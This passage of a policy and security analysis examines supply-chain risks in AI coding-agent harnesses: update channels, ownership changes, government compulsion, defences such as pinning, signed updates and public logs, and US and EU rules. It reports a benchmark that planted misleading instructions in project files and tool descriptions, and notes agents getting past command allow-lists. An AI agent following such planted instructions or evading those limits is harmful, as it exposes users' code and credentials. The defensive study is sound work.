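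Sharma thinks open weights now serve the purpose that cheap equipment served then. The model is free, but running it takes chips, data centres and trained engineers, and Chinese companies want to supply all of these. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its cloud service. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on their hardware the day it came out in spring 2026. If customers build on these products for long enough, switching away becomes expensive, even though they can keep the weights.

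The greatest dependence, in her view, is on the next release, because only the developer can provide it.

One objection is that users can still switch models easily, and Sharma largely accepts it. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and the leading regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately mix American and Chinese base models. She expects real dependence only if customized models, tools and trained engineers accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move them.

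For harnesses, the evidence so far supports the reply. Chinese developers teach their customers to use American tools, and none of the four pairings requires new hardware. Z.ai's extra usage for ZCode is the sort of reward for "staying inside the family" that Sharma describes, but it is a discount that most businesses could afford to give up. Her argument is mainly about cloud services, chips and finance. It would apply more strongly to harnesses if a developer released a model that worked well only in that developer's harness.

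Her point about the next release is harder to answer. The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. Suppose Moonshot stops publishing weights next year and offers its best model only on its own servers. The firm could keep using its copy of K3, switch to another developer, or become a customer of Moonshot's hosted service. If it chose the hosted service, it would give Moonshot the ongoing access in 2027 that it had avoided in 2026, although it would have had time to look for alternatives.

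### When the harness changes owner

A customer's choice of harness may not last either. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere, the parent company of the popular American code editor Cursor, on 14 August 2026 for $60 billion, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. SpaceX had already absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. An engineer who chose Cursor in July because no large model developer owned it was using a large model developer's product by the end of August. The engineer didn't have to install anything or agree to a new supplier, because the new owner acquired the existing update channel along with the company.

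Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. Its contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and pointed out that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken them. OpenAI proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave Cursor the longest notice the contract provided for, and decided not to give Cursor new models before then.

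Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports the figure as 5% of customers, which could be very different, since one customer may use several models. It also reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Most of Cursor's users could apparently have kept working with another company's model.

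Cursor users who wanted OpenAI's models could have used their own API keys and paid OpenAI directly. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that several of Cursor's most convenient features depend on access to models through Cursor itself, which a personal key can't replace. A firm that has kept its choice of model open may therefore still have a harness that works in part only with models the harness's supplier has arranged.

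The cut-off never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without giving an end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the editor and adds its more capable Astra models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that neither company disclosed the financial terms. For about three months, customers had to plan for a loss of service that depended on negotiations between OpenAI and a company controlled by Musk, who had sued OpenAI in 2024 and lost in May 2026.

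The harness itself changed during those months. On 30 November SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build and rewrote the interface where users manage their agents. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX's own terminal tool kept its interface but began using Cursor's software to coordinate agents. Its users therefore got a different harness behind the same interface. The change was much larger than anything in an ordinary weekly release, though SpaceX announced it openly and said it would continue to support other companies' models.

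A firm running its own copy of Kimi K3 would have had no reason to worry about OpenAI's decision. But if it used Cursor as its harness, a new supplier could have changed the software on its engineers' laptops. The firm could have responded by installing OpenCode the same day, and the ability to separate models from harnesses is most useful in situations like this.

### Who could force a harness's supplier to act?

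Cursor stayed under American law because both companies are American. A sale to a foreign buyer could put a harness under another government's power, even if the program and its staff stayed the same. Which government could use the update channel depends on which law applies to the harness's supplier. If a firm runs K3 offline in Claude Code, the Chinese government could order Moonshot to help spy on the firm, but Moonshot would have no channel to use. The American government could try to compel Anthropic, which would have a channel through Claude Code's updates.

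China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" national intelligence work. Remler adds that China's cybersecurity law requires companies to cooperate with the security services, and that no Chinese company is legally or politically able to refuse a request from the Communist Party. If he is right, a company such as Moonshot could not protect its customers by promising to refuse such requests.

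Lawyers and scholars disagree about how far the intelligence law reaches. The duty to cooperate applies "in accordance with law", and another article requires the intelligence services to respect the rights of individuals and organizations. In 2018, lawyers at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun relied on limits like these in a declaration for Huawei, arguing that Chinese law did not let the government order a manufacturer to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected in 2019 that a Chinese company has no dependable way to enforce such limits against its own government. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School argued in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024) that foreign critics put too much weight on the law's wording.

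Clarke's point seems the most important for a customer. Even if a court would read the law narrowly, the customer is relying on a company to bring the case and on a judge to rule against the security services. Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered a maker of coding tools to alter an update.

American law can also compel companies to hand over data, though they have stronger opportunities to resist. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within American jurisdiction must turn over data it controls when it receives a valid order, even if the data is on a server abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress broadened in 2024, allowed the government to make service providers help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the general procedures but not each foreign target, which is little reassurance to a German or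 Brazilian firm that sends its prompts to an American company.

American courts haven't settled whether the government can force a company to change its software, as opposed to handing over data. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write a special version of its iPhone software to help the FBI unlock the phone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting. The software would have worked only on that phone and would have needed Apple's signature to run. A selective update like this would be the hardest kind for customers of a coding agent to detect.

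Apple fought the order publicly. The FBI withdrew its request in March after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. A few weeks earlier, a federal judge in New York had refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone in a drug case. The FBI had the phone, so it didn't need Apple to send the software over the internet. An order to send a hidden update to a customer's laptop would go further, and a supplier would have good arguments against it.

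The public knows about the Apple case because the order wasn't secret. Intelligence orders in both countries are usually secret, so customers might never learn that their supplier had received one.

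## Can users keep the tool and close the channel?

Users can mostly keep the tool and close the channel if they run the model themselves. A firm can keep its coding tool at one version, put it on a network where it can reach only the firm's own servers, and continue using it, though the firm loses some features and has to bring in security fixes itself. A firm that uses a hosted model can stop most changes to the tool, but it can't be sure what data leaves, because the tool has to send something to the model.

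A government that wants to use an update channel has to go through the developer, so how well technical defences work usually doesn't depend on whether the developer is willing or under orders. Intruders are easier to stop because they often lack something the developer has, such as a signing key.

| Defence | Against an intruder | Against the developer, or a government that compels it |
|---|---|---|
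| Pinning one version and installing it from an internal copy | Stops later releases | Stops later releases |
| Waiting some days before installing | Works if somebody finds the malicious release in time | Seldom works, because a developer can hide a change for longer |
| Rebuilding the program from published source | Exposes code added during the build | Exposes a program that differs from its source |
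| Signed updates | Work unless the intruder can use the keys | Don't help |
| A public log of releases | Exposes a secret release | Exposes a version made for one customer |
| A sandbox and network limits outside the tool | Limit the damage | Limit the damage |

### Holding the tool at one version

Suppose the firm with its own copy of Kimi K3 downloads one version of Claude Code, checks it, and puts it on an internal server, called a mirror, from which every laptop installs it. Anthropic offers the setting `DISABLE_UPDATES` for firms that distribute the tool this way. Nobody outside the firm, whether an intruder, the developer or a government, can then send new program code to the laptops through Claude Code's updates.

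But a cautious firm that had pinned version 2.1.91 would have kept the hidden China marker for as long as it kept the pin.

Pinning also fixes only one part of what determines the prompt. In the formula p = h(v, f, s, d, x), it fixes the version v, but the flags f, the settings s and the text from extensions d each need a separate defence:

- **Flags.** On 6 November 2026 Anthropic added a switch that stops Claude Code from fetching flags but leaves telemetry on. The same release made going without flags less convenient. In auto mode, if Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, unless the firm has chosen to keep using the classifier built into the program.
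- **Settings.** Since 31 October, settings that a business customer's laptops fetch from Anthropic apply without the approval prompt that employees used to see for risky changes. Claude Code does now refuse a stored copy of them that fails verification.
- **Extensions.** A firm can run its own plugin catalogue, as Anthropic's *Create and distribute a plugin marketplace* explains, and users then get a new version of most plugins only when the firm changes the version number. Plugins that install by running a command are an exception. Plugins that someone has turned on in a claude.ai account also arrive separately, in the background, each time a signed-in user starts Claude Code in a terminal.

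Most of these switches work only as long as the supplier keeps them working. Volunteers who packaged Claude Code for Nix, a system for installing software, used `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` before it appeared in the documentation, and warned in a code comment that it might stop working. The comment survives in a copy of their code hosted by ORNL, an American national laboratory. A company can hold the tool at one version more reliably through the operating system, by installing it in a folder that only an administrator can change and blocking the address that new versions come from.

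### What a frozen copy misses

A firm that stops updating its tool keeps the tool's flaws. Version 2.1.265 of Claude Code, released in September 2026, repaired a check meant to keep plugins' files inside their own folders on Macs and Linux. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.263 to v2.1.266 Major Updates* (2026) advised anyone who used outside plugins to update. It also described a problem that made every request fail for some customers with API keys until version 2.1.266 fixed it. A firm that waited a few days to update would have got the repair late but might have avoided the failed requests.

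Some flaws affect many tools at once. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that six coding agents could name one file in the approval prompt and edit another. When Wiz published this in July, three suppliers had fixed the flaw, two were still working on it and one had rejected the report, according to *GhostApproval and the Coding-Agent Supply Chain* by the security consultancy ClineSec. Augment, one of the two still working on it, later decided that its tool was behaving as intended and needed no patch.

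Freezing therefore affected customers differently. Anthropic had updated Claude Code on 5 February, before Wiz's report arrived, to warn about such edits, so a copy frozen in January would lack the warning. There was no fix for Augment's tool, so a customer who froze it missed nothing.

Updating didn't help with another shared weakness either. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* reports that researchers at Adversa AI got four command-line agents, including Claude Code, to start a program hidden in a stranger's project as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic declined to change this, saying the user had consented. Adversa replied that most users don't know what they are consenting to, which seems right. For now, the remedy is to be careful about which projects to open.

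Frozen copies also miss new protections. On 30 October Anthropic added a setting that blocks Claude Code's file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every permission mode.

Plugins can also go out of date, because turning off Claude Code's automatic updates normally stops theirs, as Alders warns. A firm that turns updates off has to remember to check for plugin fixes. Augment Code's Auggie logs failed marketplace updates without showing them, so a user might not notice that plugins had stopped updating.

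### How long should a firm wait?

In principle, a firm could review every release before approving it. Anthropic published seven sets of release notes between 30 October and 10 November. Those for 9 November listed 26 changes to existing behaviour, besides new features and bug fixes. Under one of these changes, tool calls from mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write during a session, no longer raise a permission prompt, even where the user has set a rule that asks for one. Rules that forbid an action still apply. Another change narrowed a safeguard for the user's email address that Anthropic had added six days earlier. Each was one entry in a long list, and the notes may leave things out, as they did with the 60-second timeout.

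Waiting is much cheaper than reading, because other customers and researchers find some of the problems first. A simple formula shows the tradeoff:

yearly cost = m·P(T > d)·H + v·d·h

Here d is the delay in days. The first term is the expected harm from malicious releases, where m is the number that appear in a year, T is the number of days before somebody detects one, P(T > d) is the chance that detection takes longer than the delay, and H is the harm each release does to a firm that installs it. The second term is the expected harm from late security fixes, where v is the number of fixes in a year (not the version, as in the prompt formula) and h is the expected harm for each day the firm goes without one.

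Suppose, for illustration, that a malicious release appears once every two years (m = 0.5) and costs the firm $1 million. Suppose also that 12 security fixes come out each year, and each day without one of them costs $500. Nobody has measured these values.

| Delay | Chosen P(T > d) | Malicious releases | Late fixes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 1 day | 0.3 | $150,000 | $6,000 | $156,000 |
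| 7 days | 0.1 | $50,000 | $42,000 | $92,000 |
| 30 days | 0.08 | $40,000 | $180,000 | $220,000 |
| 90 days | 0.05 | $25,000 | $540,000 | $565,000 |

With these values, waiting a week is the best of the five choices. It beats installing at once unless each day without a fix costs more than about $5,360. Waiting another 23 days would save $10,000 in hijack losses but add $138,000 in costs from late fixes.

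The result depends heavily on detection times. A seven-day delay would have avoided the hijacked releases of Cline, LiteLLM and axios, which were all removed within hours. It wouldn't have avoided Anthropic's marker, which went unnoticed for about 89 days. A firm on a seven-day delay would have installed the marker on 9 April and kept it for 82 days before anyone could warn it. To avoid the marker by waiting alone, the firm would have had to install every update 89 days late all year. At the illustrative prices, the delayed fixes would cost $534,000, more than the hijacks would cost a firm that never waited.

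Delaying updates also depends on other people installing them promptly. If every customer waited a week, only researchers and the registries' scanners would be left to find a hijack. An attacker could also write code that does nothing for the first ten days, much as the SolarWinds attackers did.

Anthropic's "stable" channel is usually about a week behind the latest release and skips releases with serious faults. Customers who use it may have to wait for a new model, since a model can require a newer version of the tool than the channel offers. Anthropic also decides which releases count as stable, so someone who took over its distribution might be able to change that selection. A firm can avoid this risk by hosting its own mirror and timing the delay itself.

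The firm can reduce the downside of the delay by letting urgent fixes through early. But an intruder could label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so someone should first confirm that the flaw exists, using a source other than the release notes.

### Building the program from its source

Even with an open-source tool, most people run a finished program that the supplier built. To let outsiders check that it matches the published source, the supplier can make the build reproducible, so that anyone using the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. This takes some work because, for example, build tools often insert the date or a folder name, and two versions of a compiler may produce different files from the same source.

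Once the supplier has removed such differences, an outside group can easily check the official download by building the program from the published source and comparing the checksums. If they don't match, something other than the published source went into one of the builds. The SolarWinds attackers added their code during the build, so a check like this could have exposed it. It would also expose a developer who published clean source but shipped something else, whether by choice or under orders.

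A match does not show that the source is safe. In early 2024 someone who had spent years earning the trust of the xz project, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, used that trust to plant a backdoor. Much of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. An engineer named Andres Freund found it while investigating why logins had become slower. This was about five weeks after the first affected release, so a week's delay would not have helped either.

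Customers of a closed tool can't do this check. Even for an open tool, the check doesn't cover what the supplier keeps on its servers, such as flag values or a hosted model.

### Why a signature doesn't restrain the signer

A supplier signs a release by running a calculation on the file with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. Anthropic has signed its lists of Claude Code checksums since version 2.1.89. These signatures matter most for people who download the Linux program directly, because Anthropic doesn't sign that file separately.

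A signature therefore stops an intruder who can only swap files on a download server, but not the developer, who has the key, or a government that can give the developer orders. It also doesn't stop an intruder who gets malicious code into the build before the developer signs it.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for secure updates, limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. It divides the signing among four roles:

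- the root keys say which keys are valid for the other roles, and can stay offline in a safe;
- the targets keys sign the list of files and their checksums;
- the snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, so nobody can mix old and new ones;
- the timestamp key signs a short-lived statement of which record is the newest.

A thief who takes the timestamp key, which has to stay online, still can't sign a new program. The supplier can also require several keys, such as three out of five, for the important roles. Because each timestamp soon expires, a computer that stops receiving new ones can warn its user that somebody may be withholding updates.

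The US Commerce Department worried that Kaspersky might hold back updates from particular customers, and TUF wouldn't have prevented that. Kaspersky would have had the timestamp key, so it could have signed a fresh, valid statement that left out the latest virus signature for one power company. TUF protects customers mainly against people who get between them and the supplier, or who steal some of the supplier's keys.

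Sharing the keys could change this. If a release needed signatures from independent organisations in three countries, an order to one of them would not be enough to authorise it. But the other two would have to inspect each release before signing it, which would be hard when a tool has several releases a week.

### A public log of releases

A public log records the checksum of every release, in order, in a form that makes later changes to the log detectable. The update program refuses any file whose checksum isn't in the log. The Go programming language's tools check public packages against such a log, and some web browsers require something similar for websites' security certificates.

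The log's operator combines the checksums in pairs, then combines the results in pairs until one checksum is left that depends on every entry. A customer's computer can confirm that the log contains a release without having the whole log. For a log of a million entries, it needs about 20 checksums, since 2 to the power of 20 is roughly a million. It uses these to recalculate the final checksum and compares the result with the published one.

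Suppose a government orders a supplier to make an altered copy of version 5.0 for one foreign ministry. That copy has a different checksum. If the supplier leaves it out of the log, the ministry's computers will not install it. If the supplier adds it, anyone watching the log can see two different files for the same version and ask why. This would make a secrecy order hard to keep, and the supplier could say so in court.

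This protection depends on everyone seeing the same log. An operator working with the supplier could show the ministry a different one, so a good design has independent witnesses who sign the log's final checksum.

A log wouldn't have exposed Anthropic's marker, because every customer received the same file and the log would have contained one ordinary entry for each release. It also wouldn't cover flags, tool descriptions from remote servers or hosted models unless their suppliers logged those too. Researchers would still have to read the code, but they would know that everyone else was running the same program.

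One firm can't create such a log for its supplier, but several firms can compare the checksums of their downloads. Anthropic's signed list doesn't replace that comparison, because a customer who checks the signature doesn't learn whether other customers got the same list.

### Limits outside the tool

A sandbox or firewall restricts what code can do, whoever wrote it, so it helps against all three parties. But it has to be outside the supplier's control, unlike a sandbox that the harness starts. A firm can run the whole harness inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, and give it access to one project folder and no credentials for anything else. A hostile update could then damage or copy that project, but it couldn't easily reach the engineer's cloud keys or the rest of the company's code.

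Egress control limits which outside addresses the program can contact. Claude Code has a switch for turning off non-essential traffic, but a hostile version could ignore it and would still have to get past a firewall. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) mentions an investigation that reported that Z.ai's coding tool, ZCode, uploaded copies of users' project folders along with their Git history, the record of earlier versions. A firm that ran its own model could have blocked all of Z.ai's addresses without losing anything it needed.

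A subscriber to Z.ai's hosted models can't keep the tool and close the channel, because the firewall must leave at least one address open for the tool to reach the model. Stolen data can travel inside those requests. Suppose an engineer's tool sends 200 requests a day, each containing 500 kilobytes of code and conversation. That is 100 megabytes of normal traffic, so a hostile version could add a megabyte of other files while increasing the total by only 1%.

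The firm could decrypt and inspect the requests, but they are supposed to contain parts of its files. To spot a file that shouldn't have been sent, an inspector would have to know which files the task needed. A signal as small as Anthropic's marker would be even harder to spot.

Other permitted services can carry data out too. Engineers usually need GitHub, for example, and the Nx malware used it to publish what it stole. Network isolation can also fail. Zhu and colleagues note that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported such failures during their own cybersecurity tests.

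### How much usefulness do the limits cost?

The best figures on this come from Zhu and colleagues, who surveyed 40 coding harnesses for ten security mechanisms, such as network isolation and lists of forbidden commands. Of the 400 pairs of harness and mechanism, they confirmed 205 as present and 83 as absent, and couldn't settle the other 112. Of the 205 mechanisms present, 109 were off by default. They couldn't settle 53% of the pairs for closed-source tools, compared with 16% for open ones. They counted Claude Code as open because they had a copy of its exposed source.

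They then tested nine of the mechanisms in six harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 programming tasks. The researchers planted misleading instructions in places such as project documents and tool descriptions. Where a harness allowed it, they ran the tasks with each mechanism on and off, ten times per setting. Automatic checks measured how much of the real task the agent completed and how many of the attacker's aims it carried out.

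| Mechanism | Task checks passed, off → on | Attack checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action automatically | 77.1% → 95.4% | 29.2% → 95.6% |
| Network isolation | 90.9% → 66.4% | 57.1% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 69.8% → 35.8% | 8.3% → 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 99.2% → 97.7% | 98.1% → 50.0% |
| List of forbidden commands | 94.6% → 99.8% | 41.7% → 1.3% |
| Limits on folders | 81.6% → 81.9% | 95.0% → 46.9% |
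| Limits on tool servers | 73.3% → 73.9% | 82.2% → 54.2% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 100% → 80.0% | 75.3% → 40.3% |
| Filtering of planted instructions | 85.0% → 83.1% | 26.7% → 23.3% |

Each mechanism was tested on different tasks, so the rows don't show which one is best overall. The averages also hide large differences between harnesses. Folder limits cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. The 20-point loss for untrusted projects came entirely from Gemini CLI, which would not start. Agents could often get around a list of allowed commands by using a permitted program to run a forbidden one.

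Automatic approval is the only feature in the table that removes protection when turned on. In Claude Code, it did not increase the amount of work completed, but it raised attack success from 43% to 100%. In the trials without it, a second model reviewed each permission request, so a human reviewer might have done better or worse.

The benchmark doesn't test a hostile supplier, who could switch off any of these mechanisms in an update, so its figures for attack success don't apply to that case. Its figures for lost usefulness apply better, because an agent that can't reach the network has the same difficulty whether the harness or the firm's firewall blocks it.

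Network isolation caused a loss of 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 task checks that failed as a result, 161 needed the network, for example to download a package. Isolation hardly affected checks on the code itself, where passes fell from 437 to 436 out of 480. A firm that keeps the packages its engineers use on an internal mirror could probably recover much of the loss, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

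### A local model and an offline tool

The firm with its own copy of Kimi K3 can combine these defences. It runs the coding tool in virtual machines that can reach only three internal servers: one for the model, one that mirrors approved software and packages, and one for the firm's source code. Engineers browse the web outside the virtual machines. The tool can't fetch flags, send telemetry or contact a remote tool server, and it gets new versions only after the firm has put them on the mirror.

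An offline setup works best with a harness that doesn't depend on its supplier's servers. Codex and the open-source tools are easier to adapt for this than Claude Code, where the firm would at least have to choose between the built-in classifier and more permission prompts in auto mode. The firm also needs someone to watch for security fixes and bring them into the offline system. Waiting for those fixes is less dangerous offline because an attacker has fewer ways to reach an unpatched tool, which lowers h in the delay formula.

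The supplier then can't directly receive data from the tool, or change it without the firm's consent. The supplier could still have put harmful code into the version the firm approved. That code couldn't send anything out by itself, but it could add a line to the software the firm is writing. If nobody caught the line in review, the firm would deliver it to its own customers, whose computers may well be online.

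## Which laws and bans reach agent software?

The US Commerce Department could ban a Chinese coding agent under the rules it used against Kaspersky, but it had not publicly done so by late November 2026. The American bans already in force are mostly about DeepSeek and apply to the government and its contractors. The European Union, by contrast, will require many software suppliers to install security updates automatically by default. China has warned its organisations about Claude Code but isn't known to have followed the warning with a binding rule on coding agents.

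### Could Commerce treat a coding agent like Kaspersky?

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit dealings in information technology from countries designated as foreign adversaries, including China. The Commerce Department set out the current procedure for these bans in the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024). To ban Moonshot's Kimi Code, the department would have to answer four questions.

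1. **Is there a transaction?** The rules cover installing and using software as well as buying it, and they list "software updates" among the continuing activities that count. An update sent today is covered even if the customer signed up before the rules began in January 2021.
2. **Is it the right kind of product?** Desktop programs that communicate over the internet are covered if Americans have used them in the past year, and artificial intelligence is on a separate list of covered technologies. The product can be free. Commerce chose its wording partly to include free services, and gave antivirus detection as an example.
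3. **Is the supplier covered?** A company with its headquarters in China is. Commerce also counts a company as the supplier if it "operates, manages, maintains, repairs, updates, or services" the product. Alibaba therefore couldn't escape by pointing out that it built Qwen Code from Google's program.
4. **Is the risk "undue or unacceptable"?** Commerce may consider how sensitive the users and their data are, how likely the harm is, whether outsiders regularly audit the software, and whether independent parties could verify any safeguards.

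The first three answers seem to be yes for Kimi Code, so a dispute would be about the fourth. Commerce's reasoning about Kaspersky rested on Russian jurisdiction and access to customers' machines, and it could reuse much of that reasoning here. Moonshot would have some better replies than Kaspersky had, since it publishes the tool's source code and a customer can refuse updates and still have a working agent. But an audit of the source wouldn't cover settings that Moonshot might change from its servers.

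Having few users wouldn't exempt Moonshot. Commerce used to exempt some products with fewer than a million users or sales, but dropped this threshold because a product used by a few people with access to sensitive government information could do more harm than a popular one.

If Commerce acted, it would send the company an initial decision and give it 30 days to respond, which it could extend by up to 30 more. A final decision, normally within 180 days of the initial one, could ban the tool or allow it on conditions. Anyone who broke a ban could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Because the definition of a transaction includes "use", Commerce could in principle punish customers too, although it chose not to punish people who kept using Kaspersky.

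The rules have a weaker legal basis when applied to downloaded weights. Sharma writes that a true download ban may not be lawful. One likely obstacle is the emergency-powers statute behind the executive order, which doesn't let the president block imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok. Weights are a file of numbers, so they look more like information than a program that keeps contacting its supplier does, though no court has ruled on either.

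Commerce has also used this authority to write rules for one whole technology, connected vehicles. In July 2026, the official table of contents for the eCFR's *Information and Communications Technology and Services Regulations* listed no equivalent for AI or agent software. The vehicle rules bar certain Chinese and Russian software from new cars, but they exempt software finished before 17 March 2026 as long as no Chinese or Russian company changes it afterwards. A similar exemption for coding agents would let a firm keep a version of Kimi Code it had checked, while ending Moonshot's ability to replace it.

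None of this gives Commerce any power over updates from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the rules require a link to a foreign adversary.

### What have the DeepSeek bans covered?

Congress included two differently worded bans on DeepSeek in the defence act of December 2025. The first, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Defense Department 30 days to require the removal of "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. It also forbade contractors to use such AI in their work for the department. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research or testing.

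This wording covers tools as well as models. Congress defined artificial intelligence partly by referring to a 2018 law that lists "an intelligent software agent". A coding agent made by DeepSeek would almost certainly be covered, even if it ran someone else's model.

The second ban, which applies to the intelligence agencies, requires standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. DeepSeek's weights running inside an American company's program are arguably not the DeepSeek application, so this section may not cover them.

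For other Chinese developers, the act only told the Defense Secretary to consider issuing guidance against AI that he found to be a risk. A defence contractor therefore needs a waiver to use DeepSeek's weights on a Pentagon contract, even if it runs them on a disconnected server that DeepSeek can't reach, with a pinned copy of Codex as the harness. Unless the Secretary has issued the guidance, this section doesn't stop the contractor from running an American model in a self-updating copy of Kimi Code, even though Moonshot can replace the program at any time.

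On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security made public an order for civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party services that use its model, The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports. The department had signed the order on 24 July, according to Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips* (2026). It was concerned that government employees or vendors might send sensitive data to China. Agencies would presumably have to remove a coding tool with DeepSeek's model built in. It is less clear whether they would have to remove a tool like Claude Code, which uses DeepSeek only if someone enters DeepSeek's address.

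### Where do the wider American restrictions stand?

Officials have threatened much more action than they have taken. In July, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Uren (2026) thought it seemed certain that the administration would list some Chinese technology companies (*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). By September the administration was reportedly also considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

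The Entity List would do little to restrict agent software. It stops American companies from shipping goods, software and technology to a listed firm without a licence, but it doesn't stop Americans from using that firm's products. If Moonshot were listed, it could find it harder to buy chips, while its coding agent, Kimi Code, could keep updating itself on Americans' computers. Full Treasury sanctions would be more serious, since they generally prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all.

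Even the listings have been slow. Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms* relays a June Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the list the year before, but the administration was holding back to avoid trouble with Beijing. Commerce did add companies in November. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* describes the listing of Megaspeed and six affiliates, which Commerce suspected of diverting AI chips to China.

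The latest idea, which Reuters reported in November, is milder. The administration might make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, to discourage their use without a ban. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, which carried the report, adds that officials had so far "stopped short" of restricting Chinese AI companies. That is a slight understatement, given the DeepSeek orders and the State Department's October sanctions on a small Shanghai AI firm over alleged theft of trade secrets. But a private American business could still use Kimi K3, Kimi Code or both.

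Two House committee chairmen want to go further. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the Select Committee on China on 20 November, whose foreword compares Chinese models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later paid to remove. The report is not binding, but it recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

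The committees' investigation did include a coding tool, Cursor. They questioned its maker, Anysphere, because it had built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. The concern is reasonable, since the weights could contain hidden behaviour, but only Anysphere, and later SpaceX, could change Cursor on customers' laptops.

### Why does Europe want automatic updates?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, wherever the supplier is based. Most commercial coding agents should fall under it. The act can also cover a supplier's servers if the product needs them for one of its functions, so a server that delivers feature flags might count as part of the tool.

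The act requires suppliers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates. Where applicable, security updates must install automatically by default, "with a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism". Users must also get notice of updates and be able to postpone them. As adopted, the act applies these requirements from 11 December 2027.

The legislators had good reason to require this, because many people never install security fixes themselves, which leaves flaws that criminals then use. But it also means that, by default, a supplier must be able to put new code on its customers' machines. This helps customers who fear thieves with known methods, but it is a danger to those who fear the supplier or a government that controls it.

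The act doesn't force anyone to keep receiving automatic updates, so the firm with its own copy of Kimi K3 could opt out and keep using an internal mirror. According to the act's introductory text, users may not expect automatic updates in professional networks, especially where an update could interrupt operations. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt. OpenClaw leaves automatic updates off, but might have to turn them on if it counted as a commercial product.

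Suppliers must also, where technically feasible, provide security updates separately from updates that change what the product does, which could ease the tension. A firm could then accept a fix for a file-access flaw without also accepting 26 changes to the agent's behaviour. Someone would still have to check that an update labelled as a security fix changes nothing else. Suppliers may also argue that separating the two isn't feasible for a tool with several releases a week.

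The reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026. A supplier that learns of a severe security incident affecting its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours. Severe incidents include those that could introduce malicious code on users' systems, so a repeat of the hijacked Cline release would probably qualify. A deliberate change by the supplier, such as Anthropic's China marker, probably wouldn't qualify. The act's rule that products process only the data they need might cover the marker instead, but Anthropic could argue that it needed the data to prevent abuse.

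Antivirus programs are on the act's list of "important" products, whose makers must follow approved standards or have an outside body assess the product. Coding agents aren't on the list, so their makers can generally do the assessment themselves. This difference is hard to justify, given how much of an engineer's laptop an agent can access.

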